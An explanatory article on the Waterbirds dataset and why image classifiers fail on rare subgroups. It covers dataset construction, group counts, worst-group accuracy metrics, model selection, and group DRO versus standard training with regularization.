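# Why image classifiers fail on rare subgroups such as waterbirds on land

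## The Waterbirds images and their four groups

Waterbirds is a dataset of 11,788 composite photographs, each showing a bird in front of either water or forest. Classifiers have to tell the waterbirds from the landbirds. Researchers use the dataset to study why image classifiers that do well overall can fail badly on a rare kind of image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The standard network they trained on it had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, typically waterbirds on land, its accuracy was only 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

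Researchers suspected that classifiers rely on backgrounds before the Waterbirds dataset existed. Sagawa and colleagues were inspired by work that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list further cases from the years just before Waterbirds. Beery and colleagues studied animals against unusual backgrounds in 2018, and the usual example is a cow on a beach instead of in a pasture. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of the tench (a freshwater fish) also show the fisherman holding it. Networks meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the frame.

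The cause of such errors is somewhat uncertain in ordinary photographs, because an animal in an unusual place may also be smaller, half hidden or badly lit. Composite images remove much of that uncertainty because their maker can change the background without changing the bird.

### From bird photographs to composites

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which provides the species for each photograph and a segmentation mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues used the masks to cut out the birds, then pasted them onto pictures from Places, a database of scenes. The water backgrounds come from the Places categories "ocean" and "natural lake". The land backgrounds are all forests, from the categories "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest".

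CUB was built for telling species apart, so the makers of Waterbirds had to reduce its species to two classes. They counted as waterbirds:

- seabirds: albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern;
- waterfowl: gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon.

Waterbirds labels all other birds as landbirds, even kingfishers. It also puts some species in the wrong class, as later critics of the benchmark pointed out.

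Sagawa and colleagues chose how strongly bird type correlates with background. In their training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background. The scripts they released let anyone change the backgrounds or the relative sizes of the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, made versions with correlations of 50% and 100%, and another with the birds on plain grey.

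### The counts

CUB is officially split into training and test images. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official test set and set aside a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training. The counts below come from the appendix of *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training methods for rare groups. The groups' shares of the training set match those in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024).

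| Group | Training | Share of training set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.84% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.17% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Other versions of the training column appear in the literature. Kirichenko and colleagues give the sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, but they number their groups starting from waterbirds on water. Read literally, that would make waterbirds on water the largest group and put 184 waterbirds on land. The 95% rule can't reveal the mistake, because 3,498 to 184 and 1,057 to 56 are both ratios of about 95 to 5, whichever pair is assigned to waterbirds. The mistake is clear from Sagawa and colleagues' statement that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on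 land. The test set also contains 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, so it would be very strange if waterbirds were the larger class in training.

Smaller discrepancies probably arose because some researchers regenerated the dataset instead of downloading the original copy. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, with the two small groups unchanged. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) lists 3,506, 185, 55 and 1,049, in the order of the table. Both sets of figures add up to 4,795. In the second case, the training and validation images together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds, as in the table above. A new random draw of the validation set would produce this pattern. The effect on any result should be slight.

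### Why the test images are balanced

The 95% rule applies only to the training set. In the validation and test sets, half of the birds in each class stand on land and half on water (give or take one image where the number is odd). There are still about three and a half landbirds for every waterbird.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups with some precision. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds, and an even split puts 642 of them on land. Under the 95% rule, only about 64 would have been on land. The researchers could balance the backgrounds because they made the images themselves, by pasting birds onto backgrounds. With found data, someone would have to look for more examples of the rare groups.

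The balanced validation set is a more debatable convenience. A validation set is usually a random slice of the training data, which here would contain about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their construction departs from the typical case. They wanted to compare training methods under stable settings, and they expect that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Later work kept this arrangement, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that the rival methods they survey all use validation data in which the minority groups are well represented. Published accuracies on Waterbirds therefore depend on a supply of balanced, labelled images that someone with a real application may not have.

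### Groups, features and standard training

A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the correlated attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label, here the bird. A *spurious feature* is a part that is correlated with the label in training but does not determine it, here the background. The task determines which feature is core and which is spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to classify the background, which made the bird the spurious feature.

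In the *majority groups*, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the training correlation holds. In the *minority groups*, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, it breaks. *Just Train Twice* (2021), another paper on training for rare groups, uses the terms the same way. A minority group is easy to confuse with a minority class. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, but most of them are on water and so belong to a majority group.

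A correlation this strong can mislead researchers as well as networks. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to the background. When they drew their example images at random, the direction they found tracked the bird instead. To isolate the background, they had to hold the bird class fixed by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water.

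Standard training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, but the group sizes enter it all the same. Sorting the sum by group gives

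$$0.730\,L_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.220\,L_{\text{waterbird, water}} + 0.038\,L_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,L_{\text{waterbird, land}}$$

where each *L* is the average loss within one group. The weights are simply the shares in the table. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still be correct on 98.8% of the training images. One that ignored the bird altogether and answered from the background would be correct on 4,555 of the 4,795, or 95.0%. On the balanced test images the same rule would be right half the time, and it would be wrong on every image in the two minority groups.

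These sums show how little the average reveals about 56 images, but they do not explain the failure, because a modern network can fit both the 56 and the rest. An *overparameterized model* is one large enough to fit every training example, and ResNet-50, the 50-layer image network usually used for Waterbirds, is easily large enough to fit 4,795 photographs. Researchers normally start with a copy already trained on ImageNet and train it further on the bird images. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, the results on Waterbirds were far worse, which they attributed to the small number of images.

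### CelebA and MultiNLI

Two other datasets recur beside Waterbirds in this research, and Sagawa and colleagues used both in the same 2019 paper.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, while 22,880 show blond women.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the spurious attribute is the presence of one of these words. The smallest of the six groups (1,521 of 206,175 training pairs) consists of pairs whose second sentence contains one of these words but still follows from the first.

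Researchers cannot enlarge the rare groups in CelebA and MultiNLI by pasting together new examples. The official CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one changed prediction moves the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. The official MultiNLI test set can be scored only through an online leaderboard, which does not report accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data, shuffled it and split it into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

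The correlations also differ between the datasets. In Waterbirds, each background mostly appears with one class, and each class has a small group of exceptions. In CelebA, 98% of the men in the training set have dark hair, but so do 76% of the women. Blond men are the only very small group. In MultiNLI, about 76% of the second sentences with a negation word are contradictions, but most contradictions contain no negation word.

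## How a subgroup accuracy gap is measured

A subgroup accuracy gap is the difference between a classifier's average accuracy and its accuracy on its worst group. Both figures start from the accuracy on each group *g*, the share of the group's test images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$A_g = \frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of test images in the group, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label, and the bracketed term equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies. *Training-weighted average accuracy* adds them up in proportion to the group sizes $n_g$ in the training set of *n* images:

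$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g \qquad\qquad A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, A_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to estimate the classifier's accuracy on new images with the same group proportions. A plain average over the test images would not estimate this, because the test set is balanced so that half of all waterbirds stand on land.

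Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy that could result if the mix of groups changed after training while the images within each group stayed the same. Changing the mix changes only the weights in the average of the four group accuracies, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. Sagawa and colleagues make this argument in terms of loss, where the worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

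### One classifier, two averages

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues report one Waterbirds classifier's error rate on each group. The table below converts those rates into expected numbers of mistakes for 4,795 new images with the same group proportions as the training set, and for the 5,794 images in the test set.

| Group | Error rate | Mistakes, training proportions | Mistakes, test set |
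|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.4% | 14.0 of 3,498 | 9.0 of 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 21% | 38.6 of 184 | 473.6 of 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 40% | 22.4 of 56 | 256.8 of 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 5% | 52.9 of 1,057 | 32.1 of 642 |
| All | | 127.9 of 4,795 (2.7%) | 771.5 of 5,794 (13.3%) |

The same classifier has an average error of 2.7% or 13.3%, depending on how the subgroups are weighted. Its worst-group error is 40% in both cases, because that figure doesn't depend on the weighting.

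The worst group, waterbirds on land, has little effect on the training-weighted average. Eliminating every mistake on this group would remove 22.4 of the 127.9 mistakes and lower the average error from 2.67% to 2.20%. Halving the error on waterbirds on water would lower the average slightly more. If the groups are weighted by their test set counts instead, eliminating the mistakes on waterbirds on land would lower the average error by 4.4 points. Even with this weighting, most of the mistakes are on landbirds on water, which have half the error rate of waterbirds on land but three and a half times as many test images.

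Papers calculate average accuracy differently. For ERM on Waterbirds, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.1%, the accuracy over all test samples, while *Just Train Twice* reports 97.3%. Most of the difference comes from how the groups are weighted. *Just Train Twice* also lists the accuracy on each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighting these by the number of training images in each group gives 97.3%, and weighting them by the number of test images gives 85.9%.

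### Sampling error

A group accuracy measured on $m_g$ images would come out somewhat differently on another set of images of the same kind. The usual estimate of this sampling error is the binomial standard deviation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A_g(1-A_g)}{m_g}}$$

An accuracy of 60% measured on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 4.2 points on the 133 validation images of waterbirds on land. If the test and validation sets had placed 95% of waterbirds on water, as the training set does, instead of balancing the backgrounds, this subgroup would have had only about 64 test images and 13 validation images. The standard errors would then have been about 6 points and almost 14 points.

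Sagawa and colleagues report this standard deviation beside some of their results, for example 63.7% (1.9) on Waterbirds and 47.8% (3.7) on CelebA, where the smallest test group is smaller. It covers only the variation from the choice of test images. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the images, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. When Yang and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds with three random seeds, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a single run of ERM can apparently be off by more than the choice of test images would explain.

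Taking the minimum adds a bias. The lowest measured accuracy can never be higher than the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst. It is sometimes lower, when another group happens to do badly on the images at hand. Averaged over many possible test sets, the measured minimum is therefore too low:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\big] \;\le\; \min_g A_g$$

where $\hat{A}_g$ is the measured accuracy and $A_g$ the true one.

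The size of the bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. In the worked example, waterbirds on land trail the next group by 19 points, so chance will almost never change which group comes last, and the bias is negligible. In *Just Train Twice*, the two minority groups are only 0.7 points apart. If those were the true accuracies, and the measurement errors were independent and roughly normal, the measured minimum would be about half a point too low on the test set and about 1.4 points too low on the validation set. The bias also grows with the number of groups. With four equally accurate groups and equal standard errors, it is about one standard error. The bias will therefore be larger for a training method that brings all the groups to a similar accuracy than for ERM.

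### Choosing which model to report

Researchers train several networks with different learning rates and strengths of regularization (penalties that discourage a network from fitting the training data too closely), and they save copies of each network, called checkpoints, during training. They then use the validation set to choose one checkpoint. For worst-group accuracy, the natural rule is to pick the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Sagawa and colleagues did this in their main comparison of methods, and *Just Train Twice* tuned every method in its comparison the same way.

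This rule requires someone to label the background of every validation image, even for methods promoted as working without group labels. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains one network, then trains a second on data in which the first network's mistakes appear more often. Neither training stage needs group labels, but choosing the method's settings does.

Yang and colleagues tested other rules for choosing a model. They applied each rule to the validation results recorded during training, then compared the chosen model's test accuracy with that of the oracle choice, the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives each rule's average loss in worst-group accuracy relative to the oracle, in percentage points.

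| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 11.0 | 20.5 | 17.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the accuracy on all waterbirds and the accuracy on all landbirds, so computing it requires only the class labels. Yang and colleagues call it surprisingly effective, and it was the best of their rules on 10 of the 12 datasets.

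On Waterbirds, however, the balanced validation set helps the rule considerably. Half the waterbirds there stand on land, so the accuracy on waterbirds is the average of the accuracies on the two waterbird groups. For the classifier in the worked example, that average is 77.5%, and classifying every waterbird on land correctly would raise it to 97.5%. In a validation set with the training proportions, the same improvement would raise the accuracy on waterbirds only from 93.2% to 95.3%, a change that noise could easily hide. So although the rule doesn't use background labels itself, it benefits from a validation set that was balanced using them. The larger loss on CelebA fits this explanation, since its official validation set wasn't balanced in this way, but the two datasets also differ in other respects.

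The standard errors above show why tuning would be noisier on a skewed validation set. With about 13 waterbirds on land, one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by almost 8 points. When many models are compared on such scores, which one scores highest is mostly luck, and its validation score is too high. Papers therefore report the chosen model's accuracy on separate test images. Yang and colleagues made an exception for the case where all group labels are known. They selected those models by test accuracy to find the best each method could do, so those results are somewhat too high.

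### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

All images in a group share one label, so accuracy on waterbirds on land is the share of those waterbirds that the classifier recognizes, which statisticians call recall. It doesn't measure how often the classifier is right when it answers "waterbird", which is called *precision*.

Yang and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against other measures for their trained models. As worst-group accuracy rose, class-balanced accuracy also rose, but the lowest precision on any class fell. They describe a similar conflict with *calibration*, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. They conclude that worst-group accuracy shouldn't be the only measure, particularly in medicine, where false alarms are harmful.

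In the CelebA results, higher worst-group accuracy comes with lower precision and worse calibration. ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%, and the lower of its two class precisions is 76.4%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, raises worst-group accuracy to 89.0% but lowers that precision to 61.5% and raises calibration error from 3.3% to 8.0%. Precision probably falls because a classifier that recognizes more blond men also calls more dark-haired people blond, and dark-haired people are by far the larger class.

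The Waterbirds results show no such conflict. Last-layer retraining, which refits only a network's final layer on balanced data, has a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 69.1% for ERM. The lower of the two classes' precisions also improves, from 60.7% to 77.5%, and the calibration error falls from 12.9% to 7.1%. The make-up of the test set probably explains much of this, because precision, unlike worst-group accuracy, depends on how common each group is. In the worked example, 67% of the test images that the classifier labels as waterbirds are waterbirds. In the training proportions, the figure would be 95%, because landbirds on water, the main source of false waterbird labels, would be rare. Reducing errors on landbirds on water therefore raises precision substantially on the balanced test set.

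### Why the ERM baselines differ

Researchers judge a new method by how much it improves on ERM, so the ERM figure matters as much as the new method's. Published ERM figures on Waterbirds vary widely, even though the dataset and training objective are nominally the same.

| Source | Training and selection | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% |
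| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 epochs, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Penalty and epoch chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Best of 16 random settings, then three seeds | 84.1% (unweighted) | 69.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 97.3% | 72.6% |

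After one epoch (a single pass through the training images), the network gets almost every waterbird on land wrong, but after 300 epochs it gets most of them right. The penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which keeps the network's parameters θ small. For the second row, Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0. Across their four rows, worst-group accuracy varies by 57 points and average accuracy by only 3.5, so the average alone barely distinguishes these networks.

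Sagawa and colleagues went from 60.0% to 63.7% by trying three penalty strengths and keeping the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The 3.7-point difference is less than one and a half standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent, so it may not be a real improvement. Both networks were tested on the same images, so an image-by-image comparison could settle the matter. The 8.9-point difference between 63.7% and 72.6% is too large for the test images to explain. It could come from a different range of settings, or from ordinary variation between runs if the spread that Yang and colleagues saw between seeds is typical.

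The choice of checkpoint can change the result considerably even when everything else is fixed. Yang and colleagues compared eleven pretrained networks trained with ERM on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 76.5% when they selected the checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy and 67.0% when they selected it by worst-class accuracy. But the two rules gave the same figure for seven of the eleven networks.

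A new method's apparent improvement depends on the baseline. *Just Train Twice* reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds for its method and 91.4% for group DRO, which uses group labels in training. Measured from the paper's own ERM baseline of 72.6%, the new method achieves 71% of group DRO's improvement. Measured from Sagawa and colleagues' untuned baseline of 60.0%, it would achieve 83%. *Just Train Twice* made the more demanding comparison by tuning ERM with the same validation labels as the other methods. Later critics of the benchmark examined whether such comparisons rank methods correctly.

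### The choice of groups

All these figures depend on dividing the test images into the four groups, and other groupings give different results. In the worked example, splitting the images by background alone gives accuracies of 82.5% on water and 90.8% on land. Splitting them by bird alone gives 77.5% for waterbirds and 89.3% for landbirds. The group with 60% accuracy appears only when the images are split by both. In Waterbirds, the combination to check was known in advance because the correlation between bird and background was created deliberately.

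*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers pick the wrong groups. Its setup resembles Waterbirds, though it doesn't use that dataset. In one of its four datasets, a network had to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The spurious feature was the background colour, which matched the label in 87.5% of training images. The digits were red or green. Digit colour was not correlated with the label, but the background matched the label in 95% of images with one digit colour and only 80% with the other.

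ERM's accuracy fell from 94.3% on validation images with the same bias to 69.8% on test images without it. The accuracy gap was only 0.8 points when the test images were grouped by background, which caused the drop, but 19.4 points when they were grouped by digit colour. Both gaps varied a lot over the three training runs, with standard deviations of 11.2 and 8.0 points respectively. The background gap could be small because each background in the unbiased test set predicts the correct label for only half its digits, so a network that relies on background can do equally badly on both backgrounds.

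The measured gap also depends on the test data. Alloula and colleagues built a similar dataset from chest X-rays, with a pacemaker as the spurious feature and the patient's sex in the role of digit colour. On biased validation data, the gap was 11.6 points between the sexes and 5.8 between patients with and without pacemakers. On unbiased test data, the pacemaker gap was the larger one, at 22.0 points compared with 5.2 for sex. They took the idea from a real case in which researchers tried to close a gap between men and women in X-ray diagnosis by rebalancing the sexes, but failed. Later research found that the network relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

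Alloula and colleagues tested two remedies, group DRO and resampling, which draws equally often from each group. They changed the groups used in training and kept the evaluation groups fixed. With no remedy, accuracy on the worst evaluation group averaged 70.5%, where the groups were defined by attributes such as digit colour or sex. Training with those same groups gave 69.4%. Training with groups that combined the label with the spurious feature, as the four Waterbirds groups do, raised it to 77.9%. Balancing the sexes does not reduce the majority of X-rays in which the presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in the remedy.

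The groups used for model selection also affected the results. On the chest X-rays, the *Just Train Twice* method was evaluated by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a healthy one. Its AUC was 0.791 when the settings were chosen using groups based on diagnosis and pacemaker, compared with 0.740 for ERM. Adding sex, which made eight groups, lowered the AUC to 0.682, below the 0.734 reached with no group labels. There were only 3,225 X-rays, so the smallest of the eight validation groups must have been tiny, and noise in the minimum across groups may explain the drop.

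## The 2019 finding that rare groups are fitted in training but missed in testing

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained long enough with ERM classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but still got 40% of new ones wrong. Its errors on new images therefore did not come from failing to learn the training images, even though 56 images have little effect on the average loss that ERM minimizes.

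### Perfect training accuracy in every group

Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes the loss on a small batch of images (here 128) and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers it. They kept the penalty on large weights at its standard strength and didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of also training on cropped or flipped copies of the images.

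By the end of training, accuracy on the training images was 100% in all four groups. On test images, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy was also lower in testing than in training on the other two datasets. It fell from 99.9% to 41.1% on CelebA, and from 99.9% to 65.7% on MultiNLI, where the network was the language model BERT.

The generalization gap of a group is the difference between its performance on training data and on new data. In terms of loss, for group *g*,

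$$\delta_g = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] - \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution from which the group's images come. When a network makes no training errors, the gap in accuracy is simply the test error. The test errors in the worked example above, which Sagawa and colleagues also give in their conference slides, ranged from 0.4% for landbirds on land to 40% for waterbirds on land. The network fits all four groups equally well, and the whole difference between them arises on new images.

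The fully trained network therefore fits the training examples from rare groups but doesn't generalize from them. A method that corrects training mistakes on these groups will have nothing to correct. The result doesn't explain how a network can fit 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognize new ones. Explanations based on memorization followed in 2020.

Later work on the same dataset found the same pattern. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) shows curves in which ERM reaches perfect accuracy on every group in training but fails on waterbirds on land in testing. It reports an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%.

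### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues had set out to improve worst-group accuracy by changing the training objective. ERM minimizes the average loss. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The name comes from a wider family of methods that prepare a model for the worst distribution in a set of possible test distributions. Here the set contains every mixture of the four groups. Since the worst mixture is always a single group, the objective is just the largest of the four group losses. Training requires a group label for every image, but the labels are not an input to the network, so it can classify test images without them.

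Group DRO existed before 2019, but an earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version gives each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually. The weights add up to 1, and each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one of the groups at random, all with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
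2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If the example is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, that group's weight rises to 0.305. Rescaling then brings it to 0.289 and the other three to 0.237. A group whose losses stay high gains weight exponentially, so its examples move the parameters further.

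Even with equal weights, this procedure differs from ERM because the random choice in step 1 gives every group the same share of the training steps. An individual waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as an individual landbird on land (3,498 divided by 56). In practice, the researchers used batches instead of single examples, and an epoch took within 5% of the time it took with ERM.

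They also proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. After *T* steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the best possible value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The loss of a ResNet-50 isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover the bird experiments. The proof also covers only optimization, and a model that minimizes the worst-group loss on a fixed training set can still have a high loss on new images.

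### When all training losses vanish

With standard settings, group DRO also reached 100% training accuracy in every group. The difficulty is that a network with almost no average loss can't have much loss in any group. The average is a sum of group losses weighted by the groups' shares $n_g/n$, and no loss is negative, so

$$L_g \le \frac{n}{n_g}\, L_{\text{average}}$$

For waterbirds on land, $n/n_g$ is 4,795 divided by 56, or about 86. If the average loss is 0.0001, this group's loss is at most 0.0086. As the average loss goes to zero, the worst-group loss does too, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO.

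If every loss is close to zero, step 2 of the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor close to 1, so the weights hardly change. The gradients in step 4 are also tiny, so changing their weights would make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues note in their slides that group DRO "only controls training error".

This argument shows that the same networks are optimal under both objectives, but many different networks fit all the training images, and some might do better on new waterbirds than others. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a stronger result for linear models with more parameters than training examples, trained with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a weighted combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable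 from a given starting point fits every label exactly. Group DRO and ERM therefore end at the same model whenever they start from the same point and the training loss goes to zero. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, both methods converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, for which the two methods produce almost identical predictions. *Contextures* (2025) states that the result also holds for training with momentum, which the Waterbirds experiments used.

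The experiments fit this theory less well than the text of the 2019 paper suggests. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve worst-group test accuracy over ERM under standard settings. That is true of CelebA, where both methods had 41.1%, and nearly true of MultiNLI, where group DRO had 66.4% and ERM 65.7%. But on Waterbirds, their results table lists 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM, and they don't comment on the difference.

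A difference of 16.9 points on 642 test images is more than six standard errors, so the choice of test images can't account for it. Variation between training runs probably doesn't explain it either. If both methods varied as much as ERM did over the three random seeds that Yang and colleagues tried, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points.

Group DRO may have helped on Waterbirds by affecting training before the losses vanished. From the first step, it trains the network on waterbirds on land far more often than ERM does, which could lead to a different solution among those that fit all the images. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the end of unlimited training in linear or extremely wide models. But the 2019 experiments don't test this idea, and it doesn't yet explain why CelebA showed no such benefit.

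### Stronger regularization

If group DRO fails because nothing is left to minimize, it should work better when the network can't fit everything. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent a perfect fit either by raising the penalty on large weights (the L2 penalty) from 0.0001 to 1.0 or by stopping training after one epoch.

| Training on Waterbirds | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
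|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, 300 epochs | ERM | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| One epoch | ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| | Group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Either change raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to about 85% at little cost to the average. The same changes made ERM much worse.

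ERM gets worse because the strong penalty makes it hard for the network to fit every training image, and fitting waterbirds on land barely reduces the average loss, where they have little weight. A training accuracy of 35.7% on this group means that 20 of its 56 images are classified correctly. The 36 mistakes lower average training accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under group DRO, the loss on those 56 images gets full weight as soon as they become the worst group.

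The penalty shrank the generalization gap for ERM. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 100% in training to 60.0% in testing without the penalty, a gap of 40 points, and from 35.7% to 21.3% with it, a gap of 14.4 points. But the penalty also lowered ERM's worst-group training accuracy by 64 points, far more than the smaller gap could offset. Combining the penalty with group DRO worked because group DRO kept training accuracy high while the penalty reduced the gap.

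After one epoch, test accuracy is sometimes higher than training accuracy. With group DRO, the worst group scored 74.2% in training and 86.0% in testing. This could happen if training accuracy was recorded during the epoch, while the network was still improving. The one-epoch training figures are therefore a poor basis for calculating a generalization gap, but the one-epoch test figures are comparable with the other test figures.

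The comparison between penalties is also imperfect because the learning rate changed along with the penalty. The strong penalty made training unstable at the usual learning rate, so Sagawa and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. This doesn't affect the difference between ERM and group DRO, because both methods used the same settings within each comparison.

On CelebA, a penalty of 0.1 gave worst-group accuracies of 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO, and stopping after one epoch gave 25.0% and 88.3%. On MultiNLI, stopping after three epochs helped group DRO, which reached 77.7% compared with 66.0% for ERM, but none of the seven penalties tested, from 0.01 to 10, improved on the default BERT model without a penalty.

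The penalty may also have to be large. Zhai and colleagues proved for their simplified models that regularization makes a difference only if it lowers training performance substantially. With a weaker penalty, the final model stays close to the one ERM would produce with no penalty. This agrees with the Waterbirds runs at the standard strength, where the network still fitted every training image despite the penalty.

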